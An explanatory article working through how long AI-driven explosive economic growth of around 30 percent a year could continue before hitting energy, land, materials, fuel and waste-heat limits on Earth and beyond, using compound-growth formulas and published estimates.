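# How Long Explosive AI-Driven Growth Could Last Before Reaching Physical Limits

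## What explosive growth and physical ceilings are

The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. Some researchers think it could grow about ten times faster if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots took over the work that people now do, and they call this explosive growth. An economy growing that fast would probably need rapidly increasing amounts of energy and materials, and any region of space, whether a planet or a galaxy, has a limited supply of both. How long explosive growth could last before reaching those limits depends on arithmetic, physics, engineering and economics.

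### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the market value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the worldwide version of a country's gross domestic product. Only final goods and services count, so a loaf of bread is included but the flour in it is not counted again. The World Bank put the total at about 118 trillion dollars for 2025, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a page in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. GWP measures value, so a better medicine can raise it without using more material than the old one.

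Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes the growth of earlier years. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a constant annual rate g, then after t years it is

Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 + g)^t

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, and from this formula it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). That comes to about 35 years at 2 percent, 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. (The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at low rates but gives 2.3 years at 30 percent, which is a little too short.)

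Because growth compounds, raising the growth rate tenfold increases total growth by much more than tenfold. An economy growing 3 percent a year is about a third larger after a decade, while one growing 30 percent a year is nearly 14 times as large. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world economy has grown 14-fold over the past 75 years. Ten years of explosive growth at 30 percent would therefore match, in proportion, all the growth since the early 1950s, and a little over 26 years would multiply output by a thousand. These figures assume a constant rate, but in many of the models behind forecasts of explosive growth the rate itself keeps rising, so output grows even faster.

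### Where the 30 percent threshold comes from

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year in gross world product (GWP). Tom Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far off "transformative" AI might be. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used that word for AI that drives GWP growth to somewhere around 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. By Davidson's account, growth has risen tenfold twice before, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year over thousands of years, and then to 3 percent over a few hundred. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. That number has no special physical significance, but it is far outside experience. Even China, during its fastest years of catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than 10 percent.

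Davidson asks whether GWP will grow by more than 30 percent in at least one year before 2100. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a slightly stricter test that requires GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If a war halved world output and the economy then grew by 40 percent in a year, output would still be only 70 percent of its old peak. Neither definition requires the growth to last, and Davidson accepts that it must stop eventually. Some growth models predict infinite output at a finite date, but Davidson says in the Open Philanthropy report that these models cease to apply before then, for example when the economy reaches physical limits.

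AI could cause growth on this scale by turning labour into something that factories make. At present an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and extra machines soon lose their value without workers to use them. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first extra ones make people more productive, but later ones sit idle because nobody is left to use them. If a company sold robots that could do any job a person does for less money, the economy could expand its machines and its workforce together. Doubling both factories and workers could double output, and output could more than double because the larger workforce would also produce more inventions, which every factory can use at once. Davidson argues that a similar loop ran until about 1880, with more output leading to more people and therefore more ideas, and that it broke when people in richer societies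 began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks, though economists dispute how far to trust the models under those conditions. The loop is called an industrial explosion when robots and factories build more robots and factories without human labour.

### Energy, power and the Kardashev types

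Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. World totals need larger units, such as the exajoule (10^18 joules) and the terawatt (10^12 watts). One terawatt sustained for a year is about 31.5 exajoules.

The world's energy supply was 655 exajoules in 2025, up from 634 in 2023, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That is an average of 20.8 terawatts over the year. The Energy Institute gives a lower total of 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts, in part because it counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out much of the firewood that households gather themselves. Both figures are roughly 20 terawatts. The Energy Institute's total works out to about 2,300 watts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously.

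Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of economic output. Dividing the IEA's energy total by the World Bank's figure for GWP gives about 5.5 million joules per dollar, which is the energy in a sixth of a litre of petrol. In 2025, by the IEA's figures, output grew by 3.1 percent and energy demand by only 1.3 percent, so energy intensity fell by nearly 2 percent. If it stopped falling, energy use would grow as fast as output, and an economy growing at 30 percent a year would double its energy use every 2.6 years. Constant energy intensity is the natural assumption for a first calculation, although an economy would reach the limits later if efficiency kept improving.

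Here, a ceiling is a physical maximum on how much energy or matter an economy can use in a given region. For the Earth, the obvious yardstick is the solar power that strikes the planet. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres, for a total of about 174,000 terawatts. Human energy use is a little over 0.01 percent of that, and Ege Erdil gives much the same figure in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Waste heat matters as well as supply. All the energy an economy uses eventually becomes heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it to space, and a planet has to be warmer to radiate more.

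The ceiling on energy use rises with the size of the region a civilization can draw on. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilizations by the power they use. As most writers now apply the scale, a Type I civilization uses the energy available to a planet, a Type II civilization that of a star, and a Type III civilization that of a galaxy. Kardashev's own Type I was close to what humanity consumed at the time, about 4 terawatts, and the world passed that level long ago. To reach the modern Type I, measured by the sunlight the Earth intercepts, humanity would have to use more than 8,000 times as much power as it does now. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some two billion times what the Earth intercepts. The usual proposal for capturing much of that output is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun.

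### Stocks, flows and limits on speed

Some physical limits on growth come from stocks. Fuel is a stock because a fixed amount exists and using it leaves less for later years. Today's economy runs mostly on stocks, since coal, oil and gas make up 86 percent of the energy in the Energy Institute's total. Compound growth depletes a stock quickly. A fuel reserve that would last 1,000 years at the present rate of use lasts about 22 years if use grows by 30 percent a year, and a second reserve of the same size adds less than three more. Once the fuel is gone, energy use has to fall to what other sources can supply.

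Sunlight is a flow, so using it today leaves no less for tomorrow. It will not run out on any timescale relevant to economic growth, but an economy on Earth cannot capture it faster than it arrives. An economy that reached the limit of a flow could stay there indefinitely at a constant level of energy use. The heat that a planet can radiate at a tolerable temperature is also a flow limit, and it applies whatever the source of the energy, unless the economy uses sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway.

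A limit on speed restricts how fast an economy can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. If a complete set of robots, mines, factories and power plants needs five years to produce a second set, even when it makes nothing else, the economy can double every five years at best, which is growth of about 15 percent a year. Economists call the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting all its output the maximum reinvestment growth rate, or the Von Neumann growth rate. For growth to pass 30 percent a year, the set would have to copy itself in less than 2.6 years. Power sources have a narrower version of the same constraint in their energy payback time, which is how long a solar panel, for example, must run to produce the energy used to build it. Travel time also limits how fast an economy can expand, because nothing moves faster than light.

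Stocks and flows therefore limit the level of output as long as each unit needs some minimum of energy or matter, while limits on speed cap its growth rate. These two ceilings are independent. An economy that could never grow faster than 3 percent a year would still eventually reach the limit of intercepted sunlight if its energy use kept pace, and an economy with unlimited energy might still need at least a decade to double.

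Some limits could prevent explosive growth, while others would only end it. A ceiling on the level of output could rule out a year of 30 percent growth only if it were less than 30 percent above current output, and the sunlight Earth intercepts is thousands of times present energy use. Machines that copy themselves slowly, however, would hold growth down from the first year and might keep it below the threshold permanently. The speed of light would limit growth much later, once further growth depended on resources around other stars.

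Arguments about AI and growth often fail to separate these cases. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report, pointed out to Understanding AI that the second law of thermodynamics prevents energy efficiency from improving forever. This is a reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but it has little bearing on whether growth could reach 30 percent for a decade or two first. In the same article, Erdil argues that the world would eventually reach such limits even at today's growth rates, so explosive growth may just bring it to them sooner, with stagnation afterwards. Estimating how much sooner requires calculating how much growth the limits would allow, and Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom do this.

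## Counting the years to each ceiling at a constant growth rate

The simplest estimate of how long growth could last assumes that energy use and output grow at the same constant rate until energy use reaches the ceiling. Real growth rates vary and energy intensity has been falling, so the result is a benchmark rather than a forecast. The calculation needs only three numbers (present energy use, the ceiling and the growth rate) and shows which of them affects the result most.

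### The formula and the main results

If the world uses power P₀ today and its use grows at an annual rate g, it reaches a ceiling C after t years, when

P₀ × (1 + g)^t = C

Dividing both sides by P₀ and taking natural logarithms gives t × ln(1 + g) = ln(C / P₀), so

t = ln(C / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

The numerator depends only on how far away the ceiling is, and the denominator only on how fast the economy grows.

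Multiplying the number of doublings needed by the doubling time gives the same number of years. Earth intercepts 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, 8,700 times the roughly 20 terawatts that the world uses now. Thirteen doublings multiply a quantity by 8,192, so energy use would have to double slightly more than 13 times to reach that level. Reaching the Sun's whole output, about 1.9 × 10^13 times present use, would take 44 doublings.

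| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to intercepted sunlight | Years to the Sun's whole output | Years added by a ceiling ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 458 | 1,544 | 116 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 65 | 219 | 16 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 35 | 117 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 13 | 44 | 3 |

If energy use grew 30 percent a year from 2026, it would equal the sunlight Earth intercepts by about 2061 and the Sun's total output by the early 2140s. At 2 percent a year, it would reach those levels in the 2480s and around the year 3570.

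Most of the increase comes near the end. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would use only a tenth of the sunlight Earth intercepts after 26 of the 35 years, and it would reach half 2.6 years before the limit.

### Why the size of the ceiling matters so little

Because the formula takes the logarithm of the ceiling, each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds the same number of years, just under nine at 30 percent annual growth. An economy that could use only a tenth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth would reach its ceiling after 26 years instead of 35. The difference between the IEA's and the Energy Institute's estimates of present energy use (20.8 and 19 terawatts) moves the date by about four months. Even the Sun's whole output, two billion times what the Earth intercepts, would allow only another 82 years of 30 percent growth.

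A tenfold error in the ceiling changes the time to reach intercepted sunlight by about a quarter at any growth rate. That is nine years out of 35 at 30 percent growth, and more than a century at 2 percent. But no plausible correction to the ceiling could turn decades into centuries. For 30 percent growth to last 100 years before reaching intercepted sunlight, the Earth would have to receive nearly 30 million times as much sunlight as it does.

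The growth rate matters much more. Halving it from 30 to 15 percent nearly doubles the time to every ceiling. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011) used the same formula with growth rates from 27 years of data on world energy production. At the average rate, humanity would reach the Sun's total output in the year 3652. Allowing for the spread in yearly rates gives dates from 2873 to 21272.

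The time to a ceiling also depends on whether the growth rate is annual or continuous. An annual rate g compounds once a year, while a continuous rate r compounds at every instant. Under continuous growth, energy use follows P₀ × e^(rt) and reaches a ceiling C after ln(C / P₀) / r years. The two rates describe the same growth when r = ln(1 + g). At 2 percent a year the difference is negligible, since the equivalent continuous rate is 0.0198. But 30 percent a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.262, and 100 percent a year to 0.693. Putting 0.30 into the continuous formula would give 30 years to intercepted sunlight instead of 35, because a continuous rate of 0.30 is equivalent to growth of 35 percent a year.

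### Earlier estimates, from 1 percent to 2.3 percent

Kardashev made this calculation in the 1964 radio astronomy paper that introduced his scale. According to Nielsen's *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), he wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilization would have to be for conventional radio telescopes to detect it, and the answer was far more power than humanity had. He calculated that growth of 1 percent a year would take humanity from 4 terawatts to the output of a star in about 3,200 years, and to the output of a galaxy in about 5,800. The formula gives nearly the same results, 3,240 and 5,785 years, for his round figures of 4 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^37 watts.

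Kardashev chose 1 percent as a cautious figure, and it proved too low. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, fitted an exponential curve to world energy data for 1965 to 2024 and found growth of 2.01 percent a year. The first and last years alone imply 2.4 percent, but the fitted rate is lower because growth has slowed and the method gives more weight to recent, larger values. World energy use grew about fourfold in those 59 years, an increase that would have taken about 140 years at Kardashev's rate. Changing only the growth rate, from 1 percent to 2 percent, cuts his 3,200 years to about 1,630.

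Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, assumed 2 percent annual growth from the 17 terawatts they expected the world to consume in 2010. They calculated that consumption would match the sunlight Earth intercepts after 466 years, the Sun's output after 1,533 and the Milky Way's output after 2,729. The formula gives exactly 466 years for the first limit but 1,552 for the second, so they probably used a slightly lower figure for the Sun's power, which hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. They wanted to know how long civilizations last, and concluded that any civilization must stop growing within a few hundred years.

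The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), chose a growth rate of 2.3 percent a year because it makes the arithmetic easy. Energy use then grows tenfold every century, so each added zero takes 100 years. Starting from 18 terawatts, Murphy reaches all the sunlight Earth intercepts in just over 400 years and the Sun's total output in 1,300. Matching the output of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars adds eleven zeros, or another 1,100 years. Murphy uses this calculation to show that blind extrapolation is absurd, and does not expect such growth to happen. Past growth came with a rising population and a one-time store of fossil fuels, neither of which can keep expanding for centuries, and growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

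Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) counts atoms instead of watts. After 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. At 100 percent a year, output would reach that size within about 250 years.

These estimates differ in their starting points and ceilings, but most of the gap between them comes from the growth rate. They all assume that growth compounds. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) describes a constant exponential rate as a frequent choice for estimating how quickly a species would climb the Kardashev scale. But Gurovich found that a straight line, adding 0.244 terawatts every year, fits the past six decades as well as the exponential curve does, so those data don't establish which is right. At that linear pace, energy use would take about 700,000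 years to reach intercepted sunlight. It would take 1.6 × 10^15 years to reach the Sun's output, which is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

The argument for compound growth in an automated economy therefore has to rest on how such an economy would work. In an industrial explosion, the more robots and factories there are, the more they can add each year, and this kind of growth is exponential for as long as it lasts.

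### A calculation that starts from AI

In April 2026 Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin applied the same arithmetic to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, write the time to any limit as

t = k / r

where r is the continuous growth rate of energy demand and k is a coefficient that measures the distance to the limit. For a flow, such as sunlight, k is ln(C / P₀), exactly as above. Their baseline is world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year, which is 20 terawatts.

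A stock of fuel needs a different coefficient, because it runs out when the total amount used since the start equals the amount that existed. Under continuous growth, total use after t years is (P₀ / r) × (e^(rt) − 1), with P₀ now in exajoules a year. Setting this equal to the stock R and solving for t gives

k = ln(r × R / P₀ + 1)

R / P₀ is the number of years the fuel would last at today's rate of use. The coefficient for fuel rises slightly with the growth rate, unlike the one for sunlight, because a faster-growing economy has used less fuel in total by the time its demand reaches a given level.

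Nearly all the fuel in the calculation is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could power nuclear fusion. Seawater contains about 33 grams of it per cubic metre. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply that by the volume of the oceans and the energy fusion would release per gram to get 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of use. This assumes that fusion power works on a commercial scale, which nobody has yet achieved, and that people could extract all the deuterium.

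The next table gives their coefficients for fuel, intercepted sunlight and the Sun's total output. The years in brackets come from the unrounded values.

| Continuous growth rate | Fuel on Earth | Intercepted sunlight | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.3 (1,934) | 9.1 (907) | 30.6 (3,058) |
| 0.015 | 19.7 (1,316) | 9.1 (604) | 30.6 (2,039) |
| 0.03 | 20.4 (681) | 9.1 (302) | 30.6 (1,019) |
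| 0.10 | 21.6 (216) | 9.1 (91) | 30.6 (306) |
| 0.15 | 22.0 (147) | 9.1 (60) | 30.6 (204) |

At a continuous rate of 0.15, demand would equal intercepted sunlight after 60 years and the Sun's output after 204. The main table has 65 and 219 years for 15 percent because it compounds annually, while a continuous rate of 0.15 is growth of 16.2 percent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water (67 years at this rate) and when the speed of light would halt expansion to other stars.

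The paper's fuel results show the effect of the logarithm most clearly, because a far larger supply lasts only a few times as long when demand grows at a constant rate. By the paper's figures, the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at today's total energy use, and the oceans' deuterium contains some 25 million times as much energy. If demand grew at a continuous rate of 0.15 per year, the first four fuels would last 34 years and the deuterium 147. At 30 percent annual growth, the deuterium would last 86 years.

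An economy on Earth could not burn fuel that fast. At a growth rate of 0.15, in the last year before the deuterium ran out, it would release about 430,000 times as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a year. The 147-year figure accounts only for the fuel supply, and the heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before then.

Nachtrieb and Smith also built a simulation, in which energy producers use up the fuels one after another and build new capacity as demand rises. Energy use grows at a rate of 0.15 for AI and 0.02 for everything else. Solar power and fusion expand together until about 2100, when solar panels cover the Earth's surface. Fusion then meets the continuing growth until the deuterium runs out in 2200. Slower growth in demand delays both dates but doesn't change the sequence.

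### Data centres and the rest of the world's energy use

Nachtrieb and Smith's main claim is that AI could raise the growth rate of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year, shortening timelines from thousands of years to decades. The formula is sound, and its results match the main table. The 15 percent rate is harder to defend because it describes data centres, and they apply it to all the energy the world uses. Their source, a series on data-centre capacity, shows growth of 12.7 percent a year since 2015 and 15 percent a year over the last five years.

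Data centres' electricity use is growing at about that pace. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, which is growth of 14 percent a year. But they accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA, and electricity is less than a fifth of the total energy supply. Averaged over a year, 485 terawatt-hours is 0.055 terawatts, or 0.3 percent of the 20 terawatts in the baseline.

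Data centres have so far had little effect on world energy use. The electricity they added in 2025 came to around 3 percent of that year's growth in energy use. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that global electricity demand grew by 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Even the 3 percent a year that the paper starts from for electricity is therefore more than twice the current growth rate of energy demand.

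Starting from the data centres' own consumption gives a later date. The ratio of intercepted sunlight to 0.055 terawatts is about 3.1 million, and its natural logarithm is 15.0 instead of 9.1. At a rate of 0.15, data centres would need about 100 years to reach that ceiling, which puts the date near 2125, compared with about 2085 if all energy use grows at 0.15 from the beginning. If everything else grew at 0.02, it would be using about 150 terawatts by then, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. Data centres would not overtake the rest of the world's energy use until about 2070. (Some of their electricity comes from power stations that lose more than half of their fuel's energy as heat. Tripling the starting figure to allow for that would bring the 2125 date forward by seven years.)

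The paper's own simulation supports this correction, because it also separates AI from everything else. The simulation exhausts the deuterium in 2200, while the formula gives about 2171 with a single rate of 0.15 and about 2211 when it starts from the electricity that data centres actually use. Starting AI at 1.5 percent of all energy, instead of 1.5 percent of electricity, would give 2199, so a larger starting share may explain why the simulation's date is slightly earlier than 2211. The simulation's date for covering the planet with panels, 2100, is also earlier than 2125, but the two events are not quite the same. Real panels convert only part of the light that falls on them, so they would run out of space before supplying power equal to all intercepted sunlight.

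Starting from data centres' small share adds 40 years to the original 60, but a somewhat higher growth rate would cancel most of that delay. The IEA reports that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030, a growth rate of about 25 percent a year. If the electricity use of all data centres grew at that rate from today, it would in 67 years equal the sunlight Earth intercepts.

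It seems much less likely that data centres could grow at 15 percent a year for a century while the rest of the economy grew at 2 percent, because making their chips, cooling equipment and power plants also takes energy. A blog post about the paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), makes this point and mentions the extra demand from building 15 percent more data centres every year. (It wrongly treats the paper's baseline of 633 exajoules, which covers all the world's energy, as the demand of data centres alone.) The IEA already sees shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections holding back the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that higher energy prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data could slow the growth of AI well before any physical limit does.

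AI could also raise energy use indirectly by making the whole economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this effect would leave world energy demand 1 to 4 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. If energy demand grew at 15 percent a year, it would quadruple in ten years. The IEA assumes that AI makes people more productive at some of their tasks, mostly in office work and other services that need little energy. Its estimate therefore does not cover an economy in which machines replace human labour altogether.

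In an industrial explosion, mines, factories and transport would expand along with data centres, so it would be reasonable to assume one high growth rate for all energy use. The 60 years that Nachtrieb and Smith's formula gives at a rate of 0.15, and the 35 years at 30 percent a year, apply to that scenario. Evidence for such a rate would have to come from how quickly robots and factories could build copies of themselves. The recent growth of data centres, which still use only 0.3 percent of the world's energy, is very weak evidence of that speed.

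## Which limit on Earth would bind first

At 30 percent growth a year, energy use would take 35 years to match the sunlight the Earth intercepts, but an economy on Earth would reach other limits well before then. Nearly half of the sunlight never reaches the surface, most of the rest falls on the sea, and solar panels turn only part of what they receive into electricity. The panels also need metals that may run short. If the economy ran on nuclear power instead, its waste heat would warm the planet.

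Each of these limits can be expressed in terawatts, and the formula for constant growth gives the years needed to reach it from today's 20 terawatts. Rough estimates are enough, since an error of a factor of two changes the date by only 2.6 years.

### Land for solar panels

Damon Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He has written a series on how fast an economy run by robots could grow, which he discusses in Forethought's podcast episode *how fast is post agi growth*. For the series, he designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. Machines would unroll panels of plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick over the ground and staple them down. The panels' working layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough.

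A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder's panels would convert 25 percent of that to electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring would reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Panels on all 149 million square kilometres of land would therefore supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is 300 times present energy use, a level the world would reach in 22 years if energy use grew 30 percent a year.

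Panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. This is 3.4 percent of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, because land makes up 29 percent of the surface, a sunny site gets about 59 percent of the light that arrives above the atmosphere, and the panels deliver a fifth of what reaches them. The 6,000 terawatts is a high estimate, since much of the land is less sunny than Binder's site and the total includes Antarctica and every farm, forest and city. Panels on a tenth of the land, an area nearly the size of Russia, would supply 600 terawatts, enough for 13 years of growth.

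Carl Shulman, who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, points out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, that most of the sunlight reaching the Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Adding floating panels on all the world's seas to those on land would bring the total to about 20,000 terawatts and the time before growth reaches the limit to 26 years. Shulman also thinks cells could reach 40 or 50 percent efficiency. Doubling the output of every panel would add another 2.6 years.

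Shulman estimates that people might harvest 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, enough for a million watts per person. For a population of 8.2 billion, that is 8,200 terawatts, or 23 years of growth. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for each person alive.

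A separate estimate for computing gives a similar total. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. Data centres now use about 0.055 terawatts, so 100,000 times as many chips, each drawing as much power as today's, would need around 5,500 terawatts.

### Metals and other materials

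Binder also calculated how much of each element his system would need and compared those amounts with known reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The table gives the main results in millions of tonnes. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Known reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
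|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | about 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | about 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | about 3,200 TW |
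| Zinc | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | more than 6,000 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run short after four or five years of 30 percent annual growth, when the system had grown to only three or four times today's energy use. Neither shortage looks likely to stop growth. Seawater contains a great deal of iodine, though extracting it costs more. The design uses caesium only in its perovskite layers, so Binder expects that other designs would not need it. Tin would run out next, after about 12 years.

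Copper would run short sooner than Binder suggests. He writes that it would become scarce only after panels covered most of the land, but by his own figures, known resources would be enough for only 28 percent. Covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes, while known resources, including deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit, come to 1.5 billion. That would support about 1,700 terawatts, a level that growth would reach in 17 years. Aluminium is the obvious substitute. It is far more abundant, and the design already uses it for long-distance lines. Engineers could probably use it in the shorter cables and the converters too, though this would make them somewhat bulkier.

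The panels are meant to last only a year, so the system also depends on recycling. Without it, 30 years of growth at 30 percent a year would use up more than four times as much of each element as the final year's panels contained. Tin and copper would run short about five years earlier, and caesium and iodine after about two years instead of four or five. But Binder chose the short lifetime for economies that double within weeks or months. An economy growing at 30 percent a year takes 2.6 years to double, so it could use sturdier panels.

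These figures cover only the power system, but the rest of the economy needs materials too. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. If that grew by 30 percent annually, present reserves would run out in about 10 years and all known resources in 11. But unlike the stock of deuterium, reserves can grow, because higher prices and better machines make poorer ores usable. Copper mines already process around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Shulman argues that cheaper energy and better mining would let the economy keep moving to lower grades, as it has in the past, and Binder told Forethought that scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier". This seems right for the power system, because all the scarcest elements have a plausible substitute or another source. The argument is weaker for chips and robots, which use more elements in more complicated ways, and Binder's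 table doesn't cover them.

### Fuel

According to figures in Nachtrieb and Smith, the remaining coal contains 578,000 exajoules of energy, about nine-tenths of the total for coal, oil, gas and uranium. Oil contains 33,400 exajoules and gas 27,400. If world energy demand grew 30 percent a year, oil alone could meet it for 10 years and coal alone for 21. All four fuels together would last only a few months longer than coal alone.

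Carbon dioxide would become a problem before the coal ran out. Fossil fuels now emit roughly 38 billion tonnes of it a year, and about half stays in the air. If emissions grew 30 percent a year, its concentration there would double from the present level in about 15 years, unless the economy captured the gas as fast as it burned the fuel.

Fusion would remove both constraints. The oceans' deuterium could fuel growth of 30 percent a year for 86 years, but heat would end the growth long before then. If the world held its power use at 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times the present level, to avoid overheating, the deuterium would last 250 million years. Finding ten times as much deuterium would not allow the world to use more power, because the limit comes from heat.

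### How the Earth gets rid of heat

The Earth's temperature depends on the balance between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, which averages 340 over the whole surface because the surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent, and the Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre.

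In a steady climate the Earth sends the same 238 watts back to space as infrared radiation. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T (measured in kelvins, which start at absolute zero). With waste heat of h watts per square metre, the balance is

σT⁴ = 238 + h

where σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. When h is zero, T comes out at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. This is the planet's emission temperature, the temperature it appears to have from space. The surface is much warmer, averaging 288 kelvins (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb most of the infrared that the ground gives off, and the radiation that does escape comes mainly from colder air several kilometres up.

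Waste heat upsets this balance, so the planet warms until it radiates enough to offset the extra heat. Since the Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, one extra watt per square metre amounts to 510 terawatts. That is about 26 times present energy use, a level that growth of 30 percent a year would reach in about 12 years.

Carbon dioxide warms the planet by reducing the radiation that escapes, but its effect on the energy balance is the same as that of waste heat. Climate scientists call the size of such a disturbance its forcing. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, which waste heat would match at around 2,000 terawatts, after 18 years.

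Present energy use is far below these levels. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, the astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam compare today's waste heat, 0.04 watts per square metre, with a greenhouse forcing of 2.7 watts. At 30 percent annual growth, waste heat would match that forcing in 16 years.

By the formula alone, 4 watts per square metre would raise the temperature by about 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which both add to the warming. With these feedbacks, the usual estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3 °C. Waste heat would set off the same feedbacks, so 18 years of explosive growth on fusion power would eventually warm the world by roughly 3 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

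### Heat from solar panels and from fusion

Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and all of it ends up as new heat. A solar panel mostly diverts energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway. However, panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they also absorb sunlight that would have been reflected back to space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) concludes that solar power is "thermodynamically safe" because it diverts existing energy, but does not account for this extra absorption.

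Ground that receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 20 percent absorbs 160 watts. A solar panel there that reflects only 10 percent absorbs 180 watts. It converts 40 of those to electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, and the rest becomes heat on the spot. The panel therefore adds 20 watts of heat to the planet while supplying 40 watts of electricity. A fusion plant that converted 40 percent of its heat to electricity would release 100 watts of heat to supply the same 40. On bright desert sand, which can reflect 40 percent of sunlight, the panel would add 60 watts and lose much of its advantage over fusion. Over dark seawater, it would add almost no heat.

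If solar panels add half a watt of heat for each watt of electricity, their heat would match the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at about 4,000 terawatts of electricity. Growth would reach that level after 20 years, two years later than with fusion. Solar's real advantage is larger, because a joule of electricity usually does more useful work than a joule of raw heat. Panels on all the world's land would add about 3,000 terawatts of heat, or 6 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth's surface. So heat would become serious slightly before land ran out, even in an economy powered only by sunlight. Doubling the panels' efficiency would halve the heat per unit of electricity, and a coating could also reduce it by reflecting the wavelengths they can't use.

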